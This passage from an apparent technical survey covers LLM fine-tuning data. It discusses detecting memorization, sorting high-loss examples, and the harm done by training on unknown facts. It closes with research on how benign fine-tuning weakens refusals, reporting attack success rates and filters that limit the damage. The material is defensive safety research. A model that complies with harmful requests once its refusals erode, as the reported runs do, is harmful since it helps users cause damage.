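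That notice shows that a sequence with a high starting loss can still be memorized, but such sequences are not typical. On average, memorized sequences had lower perplexity than others. Ranking sequences from lowest to highest perplexity put 89.1% of Pythia's memorized web sequences in the top 1%, compared with 94.6% for the full classifier. For mathematics, the figures were 39.1% and 73.5%. A developer looking for text that the model might recite should therefore start with low losses and repeated phrases. The rare examples in Feldman's argument are more likely to be in the upper tail of the loss distribution.

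### Why conversations are hard to predict

Conversations were the hardest case for Pythia and among the hardest for Qwen and Llama. With all features, the AUC on conversations was 0.900 for Pythia, 0.899 for Qwen and 0.875 for Llama. Email was slightly harder than conversations for Qwen (0.892) and Llama (0.850). On conversations, loss features worked better than gradient features for Pythia and Llama, but slightly worse for Qwen (0.850 against 0.860).

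The one-step test is a weak predictor of memorization here. Among Pythia's memorized conversations, loss fell quickly for 28%, moderately for 45% and slowly for 21%. This is close to the 25%, 50% and 25% split expected among sequences outside the low-loss group if the fall in loss were unrelated to memorization.

Duplicates and templates are much more informative than loss or gradients. When Borkar and colleagues kept duplicates in the classifier's data and counted them, compressibility and duplicate counts alone gave an AUC of 0.960 on Pythia's conversations. Loss features gave 0.791 and gradient features 0.765. For chat data, counting near-copies is therefore more reliable than computing gradients and takes less compute.

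A classifier trained on another domain also works less well on conversations. Pythia classifiers trained on one of the other five datasets scored between 0.765 and 0.849 on conversations, whereas transfers between the other datasets averaged 0.961. Labels from a small model also lose accuracy when applied to a larger one. A classifier based on what a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model memorized had an AUC of 0.734 on conversations for the 14-billion-parameter version. The larger model memorized nearly everything the smaller one did, and much more. Across the Qwen models, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the memorization rate on conversations by about 2.5, although this estimate relies on only five model sizes.

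The study did not cover instruction tuning. WildChat contains real conversations, but the models were trained to continue 128-token pieces of them rather than to answer prompts. Short refusals would also need a different test, because many have fewer than 50 tokens. A model that gives the same stock refusal to a training prompt may have memorized the example or may refuse everything that way. Testing the model on similar held-out prompts would help tell which.

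### When the prompt contains the answer

In supervised fine-tuning, a model can reach a low loss on a response by copying from the prompt, without storing anything about the example. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI with canaries, artificial training examples that contain a known secret. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' questions and added 64 canaries, each with a four-digit code in its response. The prompt also contained the code in some runs, while in others the researchers had blacked it out.

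They then removed the code from all prompts, computed the loss of every possible code and ranked the 10,000 codes from lowest loss to highest. Exposure summarizes the rank of the true code:

exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank)

Exposure reaches its maximum of 13.29 when the model ranks the true code first. A model that had learned nothing about the codes would have a median exposure of about 1. Median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 repetitions when the training prompts showed the code, but reached the maximum by 16 repetitions when they did not.

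Ordinary per-example loss would not distinguish a model that has memorized a detail from one that copies it from the prompt, because both can predict the detail well on their own training examples. A developer can check for memorization by removing the detail from the prompt and computing the loss on the response again. A refusal that only restates the user's request should carry little risk of memorization, while a name or number that appears only in the response is easier for the model to memorize.

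A canary's exposure also depended on when it appeared in training and which other canaries were in the data. With a constant learning rate, canaries repeated eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 when the repetitions came near the start of training and 13.29 when they came near the end. When the learning rate declined during training, early repetitions gave a median of 8.76 and late ones 1.32. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, but reached the maximum in runs that also included more frequent canaries. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that a result for one set of canaries will hold for other training data.

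### An early warning during instruction tuning

In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) propose a score that rises before a model recites a training example exactly. They prompt the model with 12 to 20 tokens of the example and compare its output with the next 20 tokens of the original. The score is the percentage of four-, five- and six-token phrases that match, in any order.

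A 20-token continuation contains 17 four-token phrases, 16 five-token phrases and 15 six-token phrases, or 48 in total. If the model gets the first ten tokens right and the rest wrong, 7 + 6 + 5 = 18 phrases match, for a score of 37.5. The same continuation would fail the verbatim test.

Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned eight models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight epochs, on at most 5,000 examples per dataset. In most cases, the examples a model memorized had a higher score one epoch earlier than examples it never memorized. Much of the memorization happened before validation perplexity or task performance reached its best value, so stopping at the lowest held-out loss would not have prevented it.

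Slack and Al Moubayed then stopped training once the average score on the training set exceeded 20. Across the six models in their main comparison, this reduced average verbatim memorization from 18.4% to 8.3%. They describe the drop in task performance as small, but it was 7.8% relative to the best that ordinary training achieved. Adding a penalty on overconfident phrases to the training loss worked better, reducing memorization to 5.5% and performance by 5.0%.

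These memorization rates are much higher than those of Borkar and colleagues, but reproducing 20 tokens after as many as eight epochs is easier than reproducing 50 after one. The threshold of 20 may also be a poor fit for refusals, because a model that has learned a standard refusal will match many phrases in every example. Comparing the score on training examples with that on held-out examples from the same category would help correct for this. As with loss, a developer should also average the score separately for each category.

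### Differences between fine-tuning tasks

Early work showed that memorization varies between tasks. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same small model, T5-base, on several tasks. They gave it the beginning of an input text and used plagiarism-detection software to search its output for material from the rest of the training inputs.

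| Task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| News summarization | 13.98% | 22.33% |
| Medical dialogue | 1.60% | 8.27% |
| Sentiment classification | 0.78% | 0.80% |
| Reading comprehension | 0.08% | 0.15% |
| Translation | 0% | 0% |

The software also counted paraphrases and condensed versions, so the rates in the table are not comparable with the verbatim rates above. After fine-tuning, the software found exact copies for only 4.23% of all tested examples in summarization and 0.02% in medical dialogue. The high starting rate for summarization shows why it is necessary to measure before fine-tuning as well.

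Because the datasets differed as well as the tasks, Zeng and colleagues also trained the model on two tasks with the same clothing reviews. It memorized more when it learned to summarize the reviews than when it learned to classify them as positive or negative. They suggest that a model retains more of a text when the task requires attention to all of the text's details. In alignment data, a refusal with a specific explanation might therefore lead the model to retain more of the prompt than a stock refusal does, but none of these experiments tests that.

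In Slack and Al Moubayed's later experiments, open-ended instructions led to the most memorization in every model in the main comparison. Without any countermeasure, the rate was 14.3% for Pythia-2.8B and 29.7% for Llama-3-70B.

### Why a small sample misses the worst cases

Within a category, most examples show little memorization and a few show a great deal. In *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 9,723 medical questions and answers. They gave the model the first 100 characters of each example and counted how many of the following words it reproduced before its first mistake. By the tenth epoch, the longest match was over ten words, although the mean training loss was still above 1.0. A high average loss therefore doesn't rule out memorization of individual examples.

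A small sample would usually miss these cases. The longest match after training was 16 words, but the longest match in a random sample of 455 examples was more likely to be 8. If only one example has the longest match, a sample of that size has a 4.7% chance of including it.

A long match doesn't necessarily mean an example is special. Li and colleagues found that match lengths roughly followed a geometric distribution, as if the model had a fixed chance of getting each word right. If that chance were one half, about 1 in 1,000 examples, or nine or ten in this dataset, would match for at least ten words. Repeating the test on the model before fine-tuning would show which matches it could already produce.

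The surrounding data also changed the results. Li and colleagues put 200 of the medical examples into a set of general instructions and compared how well the model memorized them there and in the original setting. Many examples had similar match lengths in both settings, but some differed greatly. A list of memorized examples from one mixture may therefore not apply to another.

Small datasets were especially risky. The longest match reached 70 words within 100 training steps with 256 examples and stayed below 20 with 1,024, though the model had also trained on each example only a quarter as often in the larger set. A developer who repeats a small set of refusals to increase its weight takes a similar risk. Because the set is small, it is practical to test every example instead of a sample.

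## How to sort high-loss examples into errors, new facts and mismatches

A training example can have a high loss because its response is wrong, its text is broken, it states a fact the model does not know, it has an unusual format, or it contradicts something the model predicts with confidence. Only the first two causes are faults in the data, so a developer who deletes a category's whole upper tail loses good examples along with bad ones. Loss alone does not identify the cause, but checking token losses, comparing with a second model and scoring the example repeatedly usually narrow it down enough for a person to decide.

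### A procedure for reading the tail

1. Divide the category into bands of similar response length and take the highest baseline losses from each band, since short responses would otherwise dominate. Mix in an equal number of random examples from the rest of the category, so that the reviewer does not know which ones had high losses.
2. Find the tokens with the highest losses in each response. A wrong name or digit raises the loss at one point, whereas garbled text raises it across a whole passage.
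3. Score the examples with a second, preferably stronger, model. If the tokenizers differ, compare each example's rank within the category instead of its raw loss. If the second model predicts the response easily, the first one probably lacks a fact or a convention. If neither does, an error is more likely, though both models may share a misconception.
4. Score the examples again at each checkpoint to see which losses fall, stay high or fluctuate.
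5. Read each example, check its claims against an outside source and assign a cause.

The signs in this table are rules of thumb, and one example can have several causes.

| Cause | Typical sign | Check | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong response | High loss on the answer itself under both models | Consult an outside source | Correct or delete |
| Broken text | High loss throughout a passage or after a cut | Compare with the original file | Repair, or exclude the damaged tokens from the loss |
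| Unfamiliar fact | High loss on names, dates or numbers | Ask the base model for the fact in several ways | Supply the fact in the prompt, or cut the claim |
| Unusual format | High loss on the opening and layout | Reformat the response and score it again | Keep if users need the format |
| Disagreement | Nearly all probability on a different token | Read both continuations | Keep if the training response is right |

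Excluding only the damaged tokens keeps the rest of the example for training. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) does this by using three scores to identify noisy tokens.

A developer can use the entropy of the model's prediction to tell whether a token has high loss because the model strongly favors other tokens or because it is uncertain. Entropy is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Diao and colleagues define a conflict as a token in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. For example, a training text may contain "truncated icosahedron" where the model predicts "ball". Their method gives low-entropy tokens less weight in training. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, its average on general benchmarks fell from 81.1 to 76.5 with ordinary fine-tuning but only to 80.1 with their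 method. The two methods produced almost equal mathematics scores.

*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) argues for nearly the opposite. Training should emphasize low-entropy positions that the model gets wrong, because such a position may hold a critical token, such as the final digit of a sum. Low entropy means the model is confident, but it may still be wrong. For example, when a model confidently starts to comply with a dangerous request, the first token of the correct refusal has low probability and the model's entropy there is low. Reducing that token's weight would weaken the training to refuse.

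### Following an example over epochs

The first methods for tracking examples during training were for classifiers. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) plots each example by its confidence, the mean probability the model gives its assigned label across all epochs, and its variability, how much that probability fluctuates. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy, and those with high variability are ambiguous. Examples with low confidence and low variability are hard and, according to *A Novel Cartography-Based Curriculum Learning Method Applied on RoNLI* (2024), are likely to have the wrong label.

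For instance, probabilities of 0.05, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.09 over four epochs give a confidence of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so the example is hard. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.8 give a confidence of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.31, so the example is ambiguous. If there are only two labels, the second example also has one forgetting event, because the model classified it correctly in the second epoch and incorrectly in the third. Frequent forgetting may mean that other examples contradict the forgotten one or that later updates overwrite it.

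*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) averages each example's margin over epochs. The margin is the logit of the assigned label minus the highest logit of any other label. Averaging preserves early evidence of an error. If the margins are −3, −2 and +1, the model has learned the label by the third epoch, but the average is still −1.3. This is useful because models trained with the standard loss tend to fit wrong labels eventually, which makes the errors harder to detect (*Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, 2025).

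Any such score needs a cutoff, and *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that settings are hard to tune without clean labels. The margin method sets the cutoff by planting fake examples that behave like mislabeled ones and flagging every real example that scores as badly. A developer could plant errors in instruction data by swapping responses between prompts, or in preference pairs by flipping the labels.

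### What changes when the output is free text

A prompt can have many good responses, so a low probability for one of them is normal. Fine-tuning also often lasts only two or three epochs, too few to measure variability reliably. The boundaries of the map may also shift. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) compared model-written data with human-annotated data and found that, for a grammar-parsing task, no model-written example had both high confidence and low variability.

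The larger difficulty is that an error confined to one token barely changes the mean loss of a long response. If a 200-token answer has one wrong digit with a loss of 8 and every other token has a loss of 0.5, the per-example loss is only 0.54, too low to put the answer in the upper tail. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a related result for one class of language models. As sequences get longer, the perplexity of a sequence the model gets wrong can approach that of one it gets right, and the gradient on the wrong sequence can also vanish.

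### Tests of error detection in instruction data

In *DONKII* (2023), Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues adapted these methods to free text and tested them on three instruction datasets. They planted errors in P3, used errors that reviewers had already corrected in Super-Natural Instructions, and compared original Alpaca examples with a cleaned version. They trained T5 models of four sizes and averaged every score over the epochs.

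The table shows the best average precision, in percent, across the four sizes. Average precision is high when errors rank near the top, and a random ranking would score about the share of errors in the test set.

| Score | P3 (planted errors) | Super-Natural Instructions | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50.0 | 34.9 | 45.1 |
| Perplexity | 76.1 | 33.4 | 54.5 |
| Mean token probability | 84.3 | 48.1 | 55.4 |
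| Lowest token probability | 58.6 | 34.5 | 51.3 |
| Margin | 53.6 | 34.1 | 51.4 |

Perplexity, the tested measure closest to per-example loss, did worse than a random order on Super-Natural Instructions. Mean token probability may work better because it limits the influence of single tokens. A token with a probability of 1% counts almost the same as one with a probability of 0.0001%. Planted errors were much easier to find than natural ones, so a cutoff based on planted errors will probably make a detector look better than it is.

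How well errors could be detected also depended on their type. On Alpaca, ranking examples by mean token probability scored 62.6 for incorrect outputs, compared with 37.0 for a random order, though there were only 13 incorrect outputs. For noise such as leftover placeholders, it scored 49.8, barely above the 48.4 for a random order. On Super-Natural Instructions, ranking whole tasks by their median perplexity scored 69.3, so a developer should look for a faulty source or template before reading individual examples.

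More elaborate scores are not reliably better. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) used influence scores to filter classification data in which 20% of the labels were wrong. They worked with RoBERTa and Mistral, but with Llama-3.2 1B they detected errors poorly compared with random removal.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, come closest to a full triage. They turned training examples into multiple-choice questions and counted an example as unlearned if the fine-tuned model never chose the right option in five attempts. On average, 15.3% of examples were still unlearned after the training loss had converged. They looked for five causes:

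- The base model lacks the necessary knowledge.
- It confidently prefers a different answer.
- Similar prompts in the data have contradictory responses.
- Later data has overwritten the example.
- Training was too short.

Xue and colleagues tested each diagnosis with a matching remedy. Further pretraining on relevant documents raised accuracy on medical, legal and financial benchmarks by 9.4 to 14.1 points, while extra epochs of fine-tuning barely helped. This is weak evidence for the diagnosis, because such documents might help even if it were wrong. The result on contradictions is more directly relevant to deciding which examples to delete. They removed examples that an outside model judged wrong, but put conflicting examples that were both valid into separate batches. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.1% and worked better than removing every flagged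 example.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning on an unfamiliar fact can harm a model even when the fact is correct. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S and short factual questions, such as where a place is. They put each question to the base model ten times, each time with a different set of four example questions and answers. For each set, they collected one greedy answer, made of the most probable token at every step, and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question across the ten sets. They then graded each fact by how often the answers were correct.

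The last two columns show test accuracy after fine-tuning on facts of only one grade. Training stopped early, after 5 to 10 epochs, when accuracy on development data was highest.

| Grade | Correct answers from the base model | Share of facts | Accuracy, early stopping | Accuracy, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All ten greedy answers | 24% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers | 23% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
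| Weakly known | Only sampled answers | 17% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | None | 36% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At early stopping, it had learned most of the known training examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. By epoch 50, it had learned them all. After 50 epochs on unknown facts alone, it gave wrong answers to questions it could previously answer, and its accuracy on highly known test facts was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% at early stopping.

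Gekhman and colleagues varied the mix of known and unknown facts and fitted a line to the results:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In such a mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

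U rises with training time, so the line alone does not establish a cause. Gekhman and colleagues therefore removed the unknown examples and retrained. This made almost no difference with early stopping, but it prevented most of the decline in long runs. Training on "maybe known" facts gave the highest accuracy, above training on only the most familiar facts.

They graded facts by the model's answers, not by loss. A known fact can have a high loss if it is phrased oddly, so high loss on a name is a reason to ask the model about the fact, not proof that the fact is new.

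### Replications and competing explanations

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% within two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

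The 2024 study suggested that the model learns to give answers it has no basis for. Kaplan and colleagues argue instead that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. When they taught the model invented facts about realistic names, forgetting grew sharply with the number of facts. When the names were random identifiers, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million facts. This is good evidence for interference, although a habit of guessing might produce the same result if the model guessed only on questions with odd identifiers.

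Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that new facts also do more harm when they are concentrated in one type. They trained models on four attributes of invented people, such as university and birth year. When every example of one attribute was new to the model, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. A small number of new facts did much more harm if the training data had no known facts of the same type. Removing familiar, low-loss examples as redundant could therefore make the remaining unfamiliar ones more harmful.

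### Remedies and their costs

Kaplan and colleagues tried two remedies. Training only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, kept accuracy on other known facts at 93.1%, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. In self-distillation, they saved a copy of the model after one epoch on known facts and penalized later departures from its predictions. The model learned nearly all the new facts, and accuracy on the other known facts fell by about 2 points. On 15,000 ordinary instructions, the drop was 7.4 points with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

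Dang and colleagues reduced the harm by adding a few known facts late in training. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that mixing in old facts only partly protects them.

Another option is to change the response. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the test questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 58.7% of the test questions. It therefore got about 36% of all test questions right, fewer than before.

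In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found a similar harm with real instruction data. They split 3,468 responses into claims and tested whether Qwen3-4B-Base could recall each one when asked in several ways. It could recall 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge. Another model then rewrote the responses to leave out the claims that Qwen3-4B-Base could not recall. The table shows the results when the fine-tuned models wrote biographies of 500 people.

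| Training data | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Without low-probability claims | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Without claims the model could not recall | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

The filter in the middle row, from earlier work, uses the model's probabilities and is the closest to a loss filter. It removed fewer errors than the recall test but kept almost all the correct information.

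Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims while keeping the number of refusals in the training data constant. Biography accuracy did not rise linearly with the share in this setting. It was 39.1% at a share of 0%, 39.5% at 50% and 51.8% at 100%. The model's refusals rose from 4 to 214. The rewritten data also made the model refuse some creative-writing requests that required no such facts.

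### A worked triage of 50 examples

Suppose a developer has 1,000 examples that teach honest answers and reads the 50 with the highest losses for their length. The counts are invented.

| Cause | Examples | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong response | 9 | Correct 6, delete 3 |
| Broken text | 7 | Repair |
| Unfamiliar fact | 12 | Supply the fact in the prompt, or cut the claim |
| Unusual format | 10 | Keep |
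| Correct response the model disagrees with | 12 | Keep |

Deleting the whole tail would remove 16 faulty examples and 34 sound ones. The 12 disagreements might be answers that correct a user's false belief where the model would have agreed with it. If the category has only 15 such answers, deleting the tail would remove 5% of the category but 80% of the examples that teach the model to correct users.

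The faulty examples do need attention. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) found that GPT-4o became much less accurate and less safe when 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. But many errors may lie outside the tail. Suppose the developer also reads 50 random examples from the other 950 and finds two faulty ones. That 4% error rate is lower than the tail's 32%, but it implies about 38 errors among the 950, over twice as many as in the tail. The estimate rests on only two cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so the developer should read more random examples before deciding that the category is clean. Checking for errors will also miss accurate examples that do harm in other ways, such as short answers that weaken refusals.

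## How to find ordinary examples that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless instructions often makes a chat model comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse. Some examples contribute much more to this than others, so a developer can limit the damage by scoring the examples and removing the riskiest ones. The scores that have worked best measure whether an example pushes the model toward unsafe answers. Raw loss is a weaker guide. In one widely used dataset it mainly picks out very short answers, and the evidence is mixed on whether those do more harm than long ones.

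### How much depends on the data and the seed

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned seven chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. Each run used LoRA and 1,600 examples, and they ran each pairing of model and dataset with three random seeds, which gave 105 fine-tuned models. They then measured the share of 288 harmful requests that each model complied with, and counted its refusals as weakened if that share had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

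| Dataset | Content | Runs with weakened refusals | Median rise in compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | Coding instructions | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3 of 21 | About 0 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | About 0 |

The three GSM8K runs all used one model, OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance with harmful requests rose by 23 to 35 points. A dataset that is safe for six models can therefore damage a seventh. Full fine-tuning did more harm than LoRA. After full fine-tuning on the three instruction datasets, two of the models complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

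The compliance rate also depends heavily on the random seed. With LoRA, the three seeds for a given model and dataset differed by a median of 5 points and by up to 26. After training on Code-Alpaca, Qwen3-14B complied with 10.1%, 13.2% or 35.8% of harmful requests, depending only on the seed. For the three instruction datasets alone, the median gap between the highest and lowest seed was about 8 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 4.5. If a developer compares two filters with three runs each, the difference has a standard error of almost 4 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 5 or 6. Ten runs each would reduce the standard error to 2.

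In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 200 examples, 18 points after 400, and 22 points by the end. A refusal test at the end of the first epoch would come too late to prevent most of the increase.

The answers seem to matter more than the questions. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones written by the model itself, Llama-3.2-1B. Fine-tuning on these did far less damage than using the original answers. With the Dolly questions, refusals improved after one epoch but ended slightly weaker than at the start. A model's own answers usually have a low loss, so the result fits the idea that high-loss answers are risky. But these answers also have the model's usual length, layout and tone, and the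 experiment does not separate the effects of those features from the effect of loss.

Safety scores can mislead when the training answers are very short. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that training on yes/no or multiple-choice answers can leave a model unable to write coherent free-form text, which distorts its results on standard safety tests. A test that looks only for harmful content may count a garbled reply to a harmful request as safe, even though the model did not refuse. The paper recommends also measuring the perplexity of the model's replies. Another way to avoid the mistake is to label incoherent replies separately, as Cao and colleagues did.

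### Choosing examples by gradient norm

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the gradient norm identifies the examples that weaken refusals in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). They fine-tuned a separate model on each of three sets of 3,000 examples from Dolly's 15,000: those with the highest norms, those with norms closest to the median, and a random sample. The table shows the attack success rate, the share of 520 harmful requests that drew an answer a safety classifier judged unsafe.

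| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Highest gradient norms | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Norms closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The order is the same in both models, so chance is a less likely explanation, although changing only the random seed sometimes produces gaps this large. Bach and colleagues attribute the damage to elasticity, a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behavior. After training on the high-norm examples, the models' predictions were indeed closer to those of their pretrained versions.

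They then built the selection into the training program, which does the following for every batch:

1. Compute the loss of each example.
2. Drop examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch mean.
3. Compute the gradient norms of the remaining examples.
4. Train on those with norms closest to the median, up to 20% of the original batch.

With a batch of 32, the model trains on about six examples. The loss filter is meant to remove memorized examples at the low end and outliers at the high end, and to save some gradient computation. Bach and colleagues state that it keeps about 68% of examples, which is the share of a normal distribution within one standard deviation of the mean, but losses are usually skewed. Category B from the first section has a mean loss of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.74, so the filter would keep losses between −0.94 and 2.54. It would remove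 all 50 outliers but no low-loss examples, since a loss cannot be negative. On skewed data, the filter therefore mostly removes high-loss examples. Bach and colleagues did not test the loss filter without the gradient step, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from loss alone.

Their larger experiment trained each model on four tasks in turn: Dolly, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate was 36.7% with ordinary training, 31.1% with a random fifth of the data and 10.2% with examples that had moderate norms. Using less data explains only a small part of the improvement. Training on the moderate-norm examples also gave slightly higher average task performance than ordinary training (60.9% against 59.1%), but took about 50% longer. Choosing the examples with the lowest norms reduced the attack success rate further, to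 8.4%, but task performance was 0.8 points lower than with moderate norms.

The paper gives two figures for moderate selection on Qwen2.5-7B, 5.8% in one table and 10.2% in three others, without explaining the difference. They probably come from different experiments. The lower figure follows a single round of fine-tuning on Dolly, while the higher one is an average over the four tasks, with a learning rate five times as high. Two of the tables with the higher figure appear to cover only Dolly, but their other numbers also match the four-task averages. The fair comparisons are therefore 5.8% with 12.7%, and 10.2% with 31.1%.

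### Format mismatch

To find out what the method removes, Bach and colleagues sorted 10,000 Dolly examples by gradient norm.

| Average | Low norm | Moderate norm | High norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.35 | 3.89 | 16.77 |
| Per-example loss | 1.67 | 2.33 | 5.23 |
| Answer length in tokens | 201.7 | 54.6 | 11.5 |

They conclude that the high-norm examples differ from the model's usual answers more in format than in content. A chat model asked which of three animals is a mammal tends to begin a full sentence, while the training answer may be the single word "dolphin". The first token then has a very high loss, which dominates the average loss because the answer is so short.

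Classification tasks make up 28.6% of the high-norm group but only about 13% of Dolly. Questions about a given text make up 15.2% of the group and 12% of Dolly. More than half of the group comes from other kinds of task. Shorter examples in this data also tend to have higher loss and gradient norms, so it is impossible to tell from this experiment which of the three predicts the damage.

Gradient clipping, a standard setting that limits the size of each update, helped little. The attack success rate was 36.7% with the usual limit of 1.0, 31.2% with 0.5 and 32.4% with 0.1. Bach and colleagues explain that clipping shortens the step but lets the high-norm examples influence its direction. Suppose a batch has two examples with gradients (16, 0) and (0, 4). Their average is (8, 2), and clipping its norm to 0.5 gives about (0.49, 0.12), so the first example still has four times the influence of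 the second. The optimizer they used, AdamW, also rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients, which cancels part of the clipping.

### Comparing gradients with those of unsafe answers

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, scored examples by the direction of their gradients, because a gradient's norm doesn't indicate whether an update strengthens or weakens refusals. They started with Tulu 3, a fine-tuning mixture of 939,343 examples, and a set of 43,469 unsafe answers to harmful requests. For every text, they computed the gradient in the last four blocks of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and compressed it to 64 numbers per layer. They then removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers, and called the rest SafeTulu. Computing the gradients for Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight GPUs.

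The table shows attack success rates under an automated attack that adds text to harmful requests, averaged over three seeds.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by a language model judging content | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
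| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu was the safest on all four models, although the gradients came from a single small model. For the three smaller models, filtering by content was hardly better than not filtering, which suggests that most of the examples that weaken refusals do not look unsafe. The models' refusal rate on harmless requests changed by less than 4 points, so they had not simply become more cautious. For the 8-billion-parameter model, SafeTulu's advantage over random removal was only 2.7 points.

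Removing more data did not always help. For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rate was 33.7% with 10% of the data removed, 30.3% with 20% and 39.0% with 40%, the last of which is slightly worse than with no filter. This may be because the method also removes refusals. It removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two safety datasets, but only 7.9% of NuminaMath, a mathematics dataset. One removed example was a stock refusal of a clearly illegal request. Such refusals may resemble the unsafe answers because they concern the same topics, but Reddy and colleagues did not test this. Developers who use the method should check how much it removes from each category and review the refusals separately.

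Length only partly explains which examples the filter removed. The removed examples were 20% to 40% shorter than the others in six of the eleven largest subsets, about equally long in four, and 11% longer in WildChat. The filter more often removed failed attempts to run code, simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they stress that these are only correlations.

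The harm an example does may also depend on how far training has gone. Wang and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B's parameters while fine-tuning it on 5,000 Dolly examples. The parameters kept moving in the direction that training on unsafe answers produces. The model's safety score at first fell only from about 5 to 4, but it later dropped below 1, even though the parameters were moving more slowly by then. Removing a few risky examples might therefore make almost no difference in a short run but prevent a large drop in safety in a longer one.

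### Scores based on internal representations

A model can refuse less often and still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to make this distinction from the original models' internal states, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer begins, the gap between the two kinds of request shrank. A median of 38% of the original gap remained in versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others.

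This second measurement can serve as a quick audit because it takes one forward pass per request and no generated answers. It ranked the fine-tuned versions of each model fairly accurately by how much their compliance had risen (correlations of −0.69 to −0.93). The absolute values are not comparable between models, so a developer needs earlier fine-tuned versions of the same model to interpret them. The probes were also less accurate on requests from other sources.

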